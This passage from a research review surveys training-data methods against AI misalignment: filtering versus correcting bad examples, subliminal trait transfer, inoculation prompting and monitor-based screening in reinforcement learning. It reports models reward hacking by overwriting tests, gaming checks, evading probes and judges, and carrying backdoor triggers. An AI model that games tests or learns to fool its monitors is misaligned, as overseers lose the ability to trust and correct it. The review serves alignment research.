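The later training consisted of about 2 million conversations, including examples of refusals, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. This training reduced the advantage of filtering on the article questions from 14 points to 4, but the model with good examples stayed 22 points better than the unfiltered one. That advantage also remained after another 730 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

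The model trained on stories about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered model, with a rate of 27% instead of 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training could suppress the bad behaviour more easily because the model had learned to represent it, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But when such stories came only near the end of pretraining, the rate after later training was about 45%, so exposure to bad examples doesn't reliably make a model easier to correct.

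Every model showed emergent misalignment, including the filtered model and the one with good examples. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, they all gave broadly harmful answers.

The filtered base model also chose more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers on a personality test than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think its answers moved closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. Most of these differences disappeared after later training. Filtering barely reduced general ability, with an average of 48% on seven benchmarks compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Adding good examples to unfiltered data lowered scores by two to four points.

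Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, perhaps because most of each novel is about something else. The documents about decisions also resembled the test more closely. The textbook questions reduce this problem, since nobody wrote documents for them, but they cover similar themes.

Anthropic has trained Claude models on fictional stories, documents that imitate ordinary pretraining text, and discussions of Claude's character. In the stories, AI characters face situations like those in the test that exposed the blackmail, and they explain why they refuse to do harm. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on that test. Because the stories resemble the test, this score is good evidence that the training changed behaviour in those situations, but weaker evidence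 about behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

### Correcting bad advice or deleting it

In pretraining, adding good examples and removing bad ones are usually separate steps involving different documents. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two on the same examples, drawn from the set of bad medical advice on which Masud and Parvez tested TAME, their token-masking method. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 of these questions and answers, mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations.

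Epifano then picked some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them and their questions or replaced them with correct answers written by another model. The rest of the data stayed the same. Epifano trained a model on each version of the data three times, for 857 steps each time. The models then answered 56 unrelated questions, and the table shows the share of their coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned.

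| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the differences at 25% and 50% were statistically significant. Correcting a quarter of the answers also worked better than deleting a quarter in a Gemma model and with risky financial advice. In a separate experiment, Epifano trained a model on examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of the examples did not change the model's tendency to hack, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it by 21 points on a 100-point scale.

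The correct answers must have done something to counteract the bad ones. When a quarter of the bad answers were corrected, the model trained on bad advice about 5,100 times and was misaligned 19.5% of the time. When half were deleted, it trained on bad advice only about 4,600 times but was misaligned 26.3% of the time. The fixed number of steps does put deletion at a disadvantage, because a smaller dataset repeats sooner and the model sees some of the remaining bad answers again. But these repeats don't explain the result, since the model still trained on bad advice fewer times after deletion.

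Epifano tested further versions to find out what that was. Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping their errors gave a rate of 29.6%, so new wording alone didn't help. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with the same number of correct answers to other medical questions gave 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. Adding 1,712 answers on topics like bicycles and home repairs, written by a model told to be careful and honest, lowered the rate to 22.7% even though nothing was deleted. These answers barely improved the model's medical advice, while corrections improved it considerably.

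Epifano also tried to repair models that had already learned from all the bad advice, training each for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Generic chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrections of the bad answers | 2.4% |

Training on generic chat removed about half of the misalignment, and training on correct medical answers removed nearly all of it. The misalignment rate was the same whether or not these answers were to the original questions, so a developer wouldn't need to find the bad examples to repair the model. But the repair may only make the misbehaviour harder to see. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless training hid emergent misalignment on the same evaluation questions, but prompts resembling the original training data still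 brought it out. Epifano didn't test for this, either in the repaired models or in those trained with the bad answers deleted or corrected.

### The case for removal

Epifano deleted at most half of the bad answers, and deleting more of them can work far better. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then tested several ways of choosing which half to remove. Removing examples at random lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. A probe that caught 76% of the bad examples lowered it to 2.7%, and a language model that caught 97% lowered it to zero.

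Removal is therefore a strong option when the bad data are distinctive and a developer can find nearly all of them. It also doesn't depend on later training. Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the others before any treatment, which matters to someone who publishes a base model and can't control what users do with it. Removal also suits information that has little value as a warning. For example, Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when it is being watched.

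Removing only some of the problematic data can also help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that chooses examples by their predicted effect on the model. The researchers tested it on 900 ordinary conversations mixed with 100 in which an assistant flattered users about their business ideas. The filter reduced the resulting misalignment by 26% in a small Qwen model and by 59% in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Simply halving the amount of data didn't help.

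But removing examples did little in Rosser and Lee's main experiment, which concerned habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples by their apparent influence on each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on coding problems still brought out many of the habits. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned the habits as part of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring out. If so, deleting examples during fine-tuning is too late to prevent them. A reader who quickly repeated the test on bold type found that editing the right examples did have an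 effect, so the failure may be less general than it looked.

### The case for context and correction

Keeping harmful material but adding an explanation or a better answer teaches the model how to respond to such material. This works better than removal when later training or a user's request pushes the model toward harmful behavior. Maini and colleagues' models trained on rewritten text complied with fewer harmful requests after the mathematics training, and Epifano's corrected data led to less misalignment than deleting the same examples. Inoculation prompting similarly keeps the bad answers in fine-tuning but adds an instruction that asks for them.

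The evidence is stronger for correcting harmful text than for leaving it as it is. Only Li and colleagues found a benefit from raw toxic text, and the benefit depended on further treatment. The other successful methods changed what the model learned to write, so they don't show that the harmful originals were useful. Tice and colleagues' filtered model did very well once it had good examples, even though it had read almost no ordinary text about misaligned AI. However, many of these examples described the harmful option before the AI rejected it, so the model still learned about it.

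Correcting particular examples, like deleting them, requires finding them first, and some harmful data look innocent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examines models that became misaligned after training on datasets of false statements that contradicted what they already believed. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in each dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge their harmfulness, flagged at most 1.2%. The same false statement did less damage when the training data described a world in which it was true, so a classifier would also have to consider the framing. Epifano's general advice reduced misalignment without labels on the bad data, but nobody has yet tried it against false statements like these.

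## Training on model outputs after filtering out the unwanted behaviour

Developers often filter text that an existing model wrote and then train a new model on it. They can remove every output that shows an unwanted behaviour. In two experiments from 2025, models still learned the behaviour from the outputs that passed the filter.

### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a *student* model that picks up a trait of a *teacher* model from data with no apparent connection to the trait. The researchers made the teacher by giving a language model the trait, either by fine-tuning or through a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In the best-known case, the prompt told the teacher to love owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and the researchers discarded every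 reply that didn't fit a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. These figures come from *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version of the study published in *Nature*. The student also acquired the preference when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

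Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

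The simplest explanation would be that the filter missed some signs of the traits, so Cloud and colleagues searched the data for them. Language models prompted to classify the data could not reliably detect a trait, and neither could a model given examples of the data in its prompt. The researchers also read many examples and found no signs of the traits.

Traits did not pass between most pairs of different models. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a recognisable hint of owls, another capable model should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

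### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that a shared starting point makes this kind of transfer likely. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever inputs the student trains on. A version of the proof that uses squared error, similar to the one in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), takes only a few lines.

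Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss that falls as the teacher acquires the trait. The teacher takes one small step:

Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

This step also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. Those outputs shift by about J Δ_T, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights.

The student still has the weights θ₀, so this shift is the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One training step with learning rate η to close the gap changes the student's weights by

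Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, which converts the gap in outputs into changes in weights. The effect on the trait loss is

ΔL ≈ ∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/ε) ‖J Δ_T‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student's trait loss falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if the teacher's step left the unrelated outputs unchanged. Training on one text can ordinarily make another more or less likely, but here the trait loss can't rise because the targets come from a teacher that started with the same weights as the student.

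Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is a, and its number output is a + 2b. The teacher raises a by 0.1, so its number output rises by 0.1. A student that trains to match the new number output, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises a by 0.01 and b by 0.02. It now prefers owls slightly more, although it trained only on numbers. In a student with different starting weights, the number output might fall as a rises, with a slope of −1 for a and 2 for b. To close the same gap, this student would lower a by 0.01 and prefer owls less.

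The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and it covers only a single training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits, like the one Cloud and colleagues used. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten. The student saw only images of random noise and trained to match the teacher's three extra outputs. The student then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

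The student's gradient was positively aligned with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps. The alignment was weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A developer could use this defence only against a known trait, because it requires the trait's gradient. A milder defence, which keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

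The amount of transfer also depends on how far the teacher has moved and what information its outputs carry. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhang and Chen found that students learned less when the teacher had moved far from the starting point they shared, where the approximation behind the theorem breaks down. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing images, then trained students only on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. A small, fully connected network picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion. Two convolutional networks, which are common for images, picked up almost none.

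### When it works in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in language models the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the student's training numbers, the student learned almost none of the trait. For a few animals, such as giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated preference, and subliminal learning also failed. The researchers suggest that transfer between different models fails because the models represent concepts with different vectors.

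Other follow-ups found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The *rank* of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. Students usually learned the trait best at a medium rank, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model fine-tuned on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves about 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 13% of the time without a system prompt.

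Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only when they combined low-rank training with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the weak signal.

Subliminal learning isn't an artifact of LoRA in neural networks generally, because the digit classifiers learned subliminally without it. But for a developer who trains all of a language model's weights, the risk may be smaller than the first results suggested. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

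### Is the trace meaningless?

A model told to love cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether such meaningful associations pass the preference from teacher to student. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but it made the student's change in preference 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental links in the weights contribute a lot to the effect. If so, prompts about similar animals, such as lions and tigers, need not lead to similar numbers.

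*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found more order than this account predicts. Related traits tended to change the probabilities of the numbers in similar ways, and students often picked up a trait related to the teacher's. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's log-probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, covering several models and kinds of data, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tested a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the largest change.

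Detecting a trait in the data has become easier since 2025, at least in simple cases. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the student trains without the prompt that the teacher had. The average training loss is then

loss = constant + D(teacher with its prompt ‖ student without it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when both give the same probabilities. Training therefore pushes the student to act as if it had received the teacher's prompt. It should also be possible to recover the prompt by keeping the original model's weights fixed and searching for the instruction that best predicts the data.

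Their method first finds a list of numbers that acts as a prompt. It then asks the model to put this list into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. With data from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven other search methods never named it, but an earlier method of the same kind did nearly as well as this one. The method also found traits in data that had not influenced a student model, so a dataset isn't necessarily clean just because one student trained on it is harmless. These tests used a copy of the teacher's original model and a trait that fits in a short prompt, which makes the search easier than it would be for data of unknown origin.

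Giving the student a different base model from the teacher doesn't always prevent transfer, either. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. They also confirmed that transfer to other models can occur through existing preference data, when an algorithm has selected the data for agreement with a hidden prompt.

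### Teaching a preference by choosing what to mask

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on lists of numbers from a uniform random number generator. Using gradients, they estimated how much each number would push the model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. They then trained new students on the same lists, with the loss masked on 27% of the numbers.

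| Training | Answers naming elephants |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Random numbers masked | About 20% |
| Numbers that push most towards elephants masked | Almost 0% |
| Numbers that push most away from elephants masked | 80% |

The numbers contained no information about elephants, so the preference must have come from the choice of which ones to mask. A developer therefore can't judge a filtered dataset only by what remains in it. Long and Paulo call the result preliminary and don't know why the method works so well. They also chose the mask to produce this preference, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary safety filter would have such an effect by accident.

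### Training a reward hacker on honest answers

In the second experiment, the data was obviously connected to the unwanted behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass such a test only by writing a special exception for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

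The researchers generated answers with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. The model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used a judge model to select honest ones, then checked these by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning followed by an honest solution.

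Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking, a change they call *recontextualisation*. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they trained it on its honest answers and kept the prompt, it hacked less.

Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualised training on honest answers caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack when told to rather than in general. Recontextualised training on hacks would be a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking.

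### How suspicious was the reasoning?

The filter checked only the final code. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed that the test was wrong and considered working around it, but wrote a correct function. In another answer, it planned to return the wrong number to satisfy the tests, but wrote correct code. Training rewarded the model for predicting this reasoning as well as the correct code.

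The original post quoted several suspicious passages, and a reader asked whether they were typical. The researchers then drew ten examples at random and rated two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent. They also used a judge model to check the whole dataset. Half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of the tests, 32% a stated intention to pass them, and 20% an observation that a test was wrong.

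The same reader considered these shares quite large, but the share of clearly suspicious traces is probably well below one-half, because a programmer who can see the tests has good reason to mention them and can want to pass them without wanting to cheat. The researchers rated one trace as borderline mainly because the model wrote that it would make sure its solution passed all the tests.

Another possible cause is the selection of problems. If the filter had removed the problems that were easiest to hack, talk of hacking would have appeared in the training data mainly on problems where hacking made little sense. Sampling ten answers to each problem reduces this bias, because even problems that often led to hacks usually got at least one honest answer.

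### A hidden trace or visible reasoning

Both experiments train a student on the teacher's answers without the prompt that shaped them. Readers of the reward-hacking post recognised this as a known way of building a prompt's effects into a model, and some found the result unsurprising. In the owl experiment, the effect survived filtering through a statistical pattern in the answers that people could not see. It is unclear which part of the answers transmitted the effect in the reward-hacking experiment, but it may have been the visible reasoning about tests.

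To test whether the effect was purely subliminal, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, since a purely subliminal effect should mostly disappear when the base model changes. GPT-4o hacked more after recontextualised training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a great deal to begin with, hacked less than before, but still more than they did after training with the original prompt. The researchers conclude that the visible reasoning accounts for at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

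One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of traces that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Several readers suggested training on the code without the reasoning. If hacking still rose in GPT-4o-mini but not in the other models, that would suggest a hidden signal in the data.

The choice of defence depends on the answer. A developer can also filter out suspicious reasoning, but that won't remove a pattern that no classifier detects. Training a different base model on the data usually stops a hidden trace from passing on the behaviour, but it leaves the visible reasoning in place.

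Azarbal and colleagues tested only this kind of programming problem and a multiple-choice version of it. They think recontextualisation is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry that any training that makes a model think more about hacking could also make it hack more, however well the developer labels the final answers.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompt in the opposite direction. The developer trains the model on the bad answers with an instruction that asks for them, then removes the instruction at deployment.

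*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary fine-tuning. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 somewhat less likely to learn to use capitals, but did not have this effect on a Qwen model.

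Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score, which equals the word's probability minus 1, shrinks from −0.99 to −0.1. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

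This also fits the reward-hacking result. The honest answers discussed tests more than GPT-4o-mini normally would, and the prompt that led to this was missing during training. The model's default behaviour therefore had to change for it to predict the reasoning.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples removed almost all the broad misbehaviour in each case, and the models still learned the narrow habit. A similar prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect. They also report early evidence that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

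A developer has to describe the unwanted behaviour but may not need to find the examples that contain it. In one test, half of the training examples contained insecure code and a secret trigger phrase, which taught the model to misbehave whenever the phrase appeared. Tan and colleagues added the same instruction to every example, saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This largely disabled the trigger, even though the instruction didn't specify the phrase or the affected examples.

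The instruction has to elicit the behaviour from the model before training, which a developer can check easily. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction elicits the behaviour before training, the better it suppresses it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the original model refused. The best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play a wicked advisor, worked better.

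Inoculation also leaves the behaviour in the model, where other prompts can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated on insecure code still became broadly misaligned when given a system prompt, not used in training, stating that they write insecure code. Adding harmless data can make this worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed inoculated examples of reward hacking with four times as many clean ones, and misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt rose from 7% to 16%. The rate under an ordinary prompt didn't change, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed the increase.

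## Dropping flagged episodes from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't clean all the data in advance, because the model writes new answers throughout training. A monitor has to check each answer before the update. Screening drops the answers that the monitor flags, while a penalty lowers their reward. With either method, reward hacks that the monitor misses still go into the update.

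### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a programming problem. Four are hacks, which pass the tests without solving the problem, and the monitor flags three of them. The other four are honest attempts, of which one succeeds and three fail. The hacks and the success each earn a reward of 1, and the failures earn 0.

If the developer does nothing, the missed hack's advantage over the group's average is 1 − 5/8 = +0.375 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Removing the three flagged hacks lowers the average to 2/5 across the remaining five answers and raises the advantage to +0.6. If the developer instead keeps the flagged hacks and scores them −1, the average falls to −1/8 and the advantage rises to +1.125.

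| Answers | No treatment | Screening | Flagged hacks scored 0 | Flagged hacks scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged hack | +0.375 | No update | −0.25 | −0.875 |
| Missed hack | +0.375 | +0.6 | +0.75 | +1.125 |
| Honest success | +0.375 | +0.6 | +0.75 | +1.125 |
| Each honest failure | −0.625 | −0.4 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Sum over the four hacks | +1.5 | +0.6 | 0 | −1.5 |

Every treatment reinforces the missed hack more strongly than no treatment does, and exactly as strongly as the honest success. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the missed hack's four values to +0.77, +1.22, +1.73 and +1.44, which are still higher with every treatment than without one.

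The sum in the last row roughly measures how strongly the update reinforces whatever the four hacks have in common. Screening makes the sum smaller, but it is still positive. In this example, only a negative score for flagged hacks makes it negative, but that treatment also creates the widest gap between flagged and missed hacks, so it gives the model the strongest incentive to hack in ways the monitor misses.

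*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes a grading agent that set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero during training, before recomputing the group's average. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout. This figure excludes any hacks the grader missed, and the developers had also repaired hackable tasks before training, so it isn't clear how much the zero reward contributed to the low rate.

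### Screening with perfect labels

If the monitor catches every hack, screening should leave none to reinforce. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Their training environment had a deliberate flaw that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Because they knew the flaw, they could label every hack correctly.

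They had published a smaller version of the experiment in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps for each setting. Without treatment, the model hacked about 79% of test problems by the end of training. With perfect labels, the rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Across all runs with perfect or imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, which are too few to show which treatment is safer. At the same monitor accuracy, screening harmed the model's programming performance less than penalties did, by about two percentage points.

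Screening looked worse in the 2026 study, which used ten runs of 400 steps. Hacking emerged in four of the runs, even though the labels were still perfect.

The cause was how the researchers defined a hack. They counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and also failed to solve the problem. A correct solution that overwrote the function therefore stayed in training and earned full reward. This reinforced overwriting the tests, which produced hacks on problems the model couldn't solve. In one run where hacking broke out, most of the answers left after screening included an attempt to overwrite the tests. Screening removed the hacks from training but didn't discourage overwriting, whereas a penalty would have discouraged it whenever it led to a hack.

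### When the monitor makes mistakes

A developer who doesn't know the flaw has to rely on an imperfect monitor. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds. A probe trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming caught 51% of the hacks in a test set of programming answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers. A judge, a much larger Qwen model that read the answers, caught 67% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the rest.

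Penalties based on these monitors did little to prevent hacking, which still emerged in most runs. With probe penalties, the model first learned to produce hacks that the probe would have missed even when reading the original model's activations. After hacking had become common, the model's internal representations also shifted. When the researchers ran the same answers through the original and trained models, the probe's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations. This shift is worrying because it could make other tools that read activations unreliable without visibly changing the answers.

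Screening with the probe prevented the shift entirely, but the model still learned to hack in forms the probe missed. Screening with the judge brought no benefit. A flagged hack contributes nothing to the update, and a missed one usually receives a positive advantage. Hacks themselves therefore almost never push the model away from hacking, so hacking declines only if training reinforces honest successes faster than hacks.

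Screening also reduces the amount of training data. If the monitor flags most of a group, few answers remain to compare, and the group may give no signal. In one of the 2025 runs, the monitor screened out more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed had a larger influence on the update.

Under a penalty, a hack can lose out on average even if the monitor misses some. In the programming environment, a passing answer earned 3.5 points and a failing one usually earned 0.5, while the penalty was 3 points. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns

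0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. Around the time hacking broke out, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 after subtracting the penalties for false alarms. At the 20% success rate with which the model started, the same calculation gives 0.8 for an honest attempt, no more than for a hack. This may be why easier problems helped. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, and hacking also began about 70 steps later.

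The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random and stay random during training. Wong and colleagues simulated such a monitor by randomly flipping some of the perfect labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors are consistent, so a model can learn which hacks the monitor misses. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work during training.

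In three of the runs with penalties from the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges that weren't used in those runs also lost 30–34% of their accuracy, so a developer can't assume that a second judge will catch what the first one misses. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a better result with a second detector of a different kind. A penalty from a detector based on word statistics worked at first, but by step 240 that detector rated cheating answers as less suspicious than honest ones, and 46% of passing answers were cheating. The second detector, which wasn't part of the reward, still flagged 96% of the cheating answers.

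Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but shifted the model's representations more. Light penalties often failed to stop hacking. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. The researchers count this collapse as another way of evading the monitor.

They recommend using probes for screening and capable judges for penalties, with a threshold in both cases that catches most hacks even if it also raises many false alarms. They tried this in a medical chat environment where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Their improved method combined screening, easier questions and a lower threshold for the probe. At that threshold, the probe caught 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the others. Sycophancy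 was 22 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, matching a model trained without the flawed reward, and performance fell by only about one point.

The same approach largely failed in an environment where the model wrote biographies and could earn reward by inventing facts. There the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The improved method lowered hacking by 9 points, and runs without screening did slightly better. A penalty from a more capable judge, with a lower threshold and easier examples, lowered hacking by 86 points. All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and from flaws the researchers knew about.

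### When discarding works better than punishing

In one setting outside language models, discarding suspect data worked better than penalizing it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies agents in small grid worlds and simulated robots. These agents learn repeatedly from stored steps, each recorded with its action and reward. The paper's method, MCVL, decides whether to store a step whose reward is unexpected.

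MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new step and one without. It then estimates how much reward each copy would collect, using what the agent has learned so far about which outcomes are valuable. It stores the step only if

estimated return with the step ≥ estimated return without it

If both estimates are within ε of the true values, MCVL will reject any step that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, because the two errors can add up to at most 2ε.

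In a grid world where the agent moves a box, Opryshko and colleagues compared discarding rejected steps with storing them and giving them a large negative reward. Punishment was less effective because it interfered with how this detector works. The stored punishments discouraged hacking in the temporary copies as well as in the agent. A copy trained on a new hack then failed to adopt it, so the comparison no longer showed what the hack would have taught. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, penalties similarly altered the activations that the probe read.

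MCVL needs some initial data without hacks, and without such data it did no better than ordinary training. In the robot tasks, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The check may matter less than the clean data. Without the check, an agent that kept using a reward model learned from the initial data matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks.

### Filtering before reinforcement learning begins

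Clean initial data matters for language models too. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one, and these answers may already contain hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test. It can cheat because it can edit both, but the researchers can still check exactly whether its solution is correct.

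Researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, in which the model had cheated without being asked to because it couldn't find a solution. Filtering by test results could not remove these answers because the model had cheated in order to pass the test.

After fine-tuning on this data, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters hardly cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate to 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning, and neither did five of the other seven models tested. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on one benchmark, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5 model to 38%.

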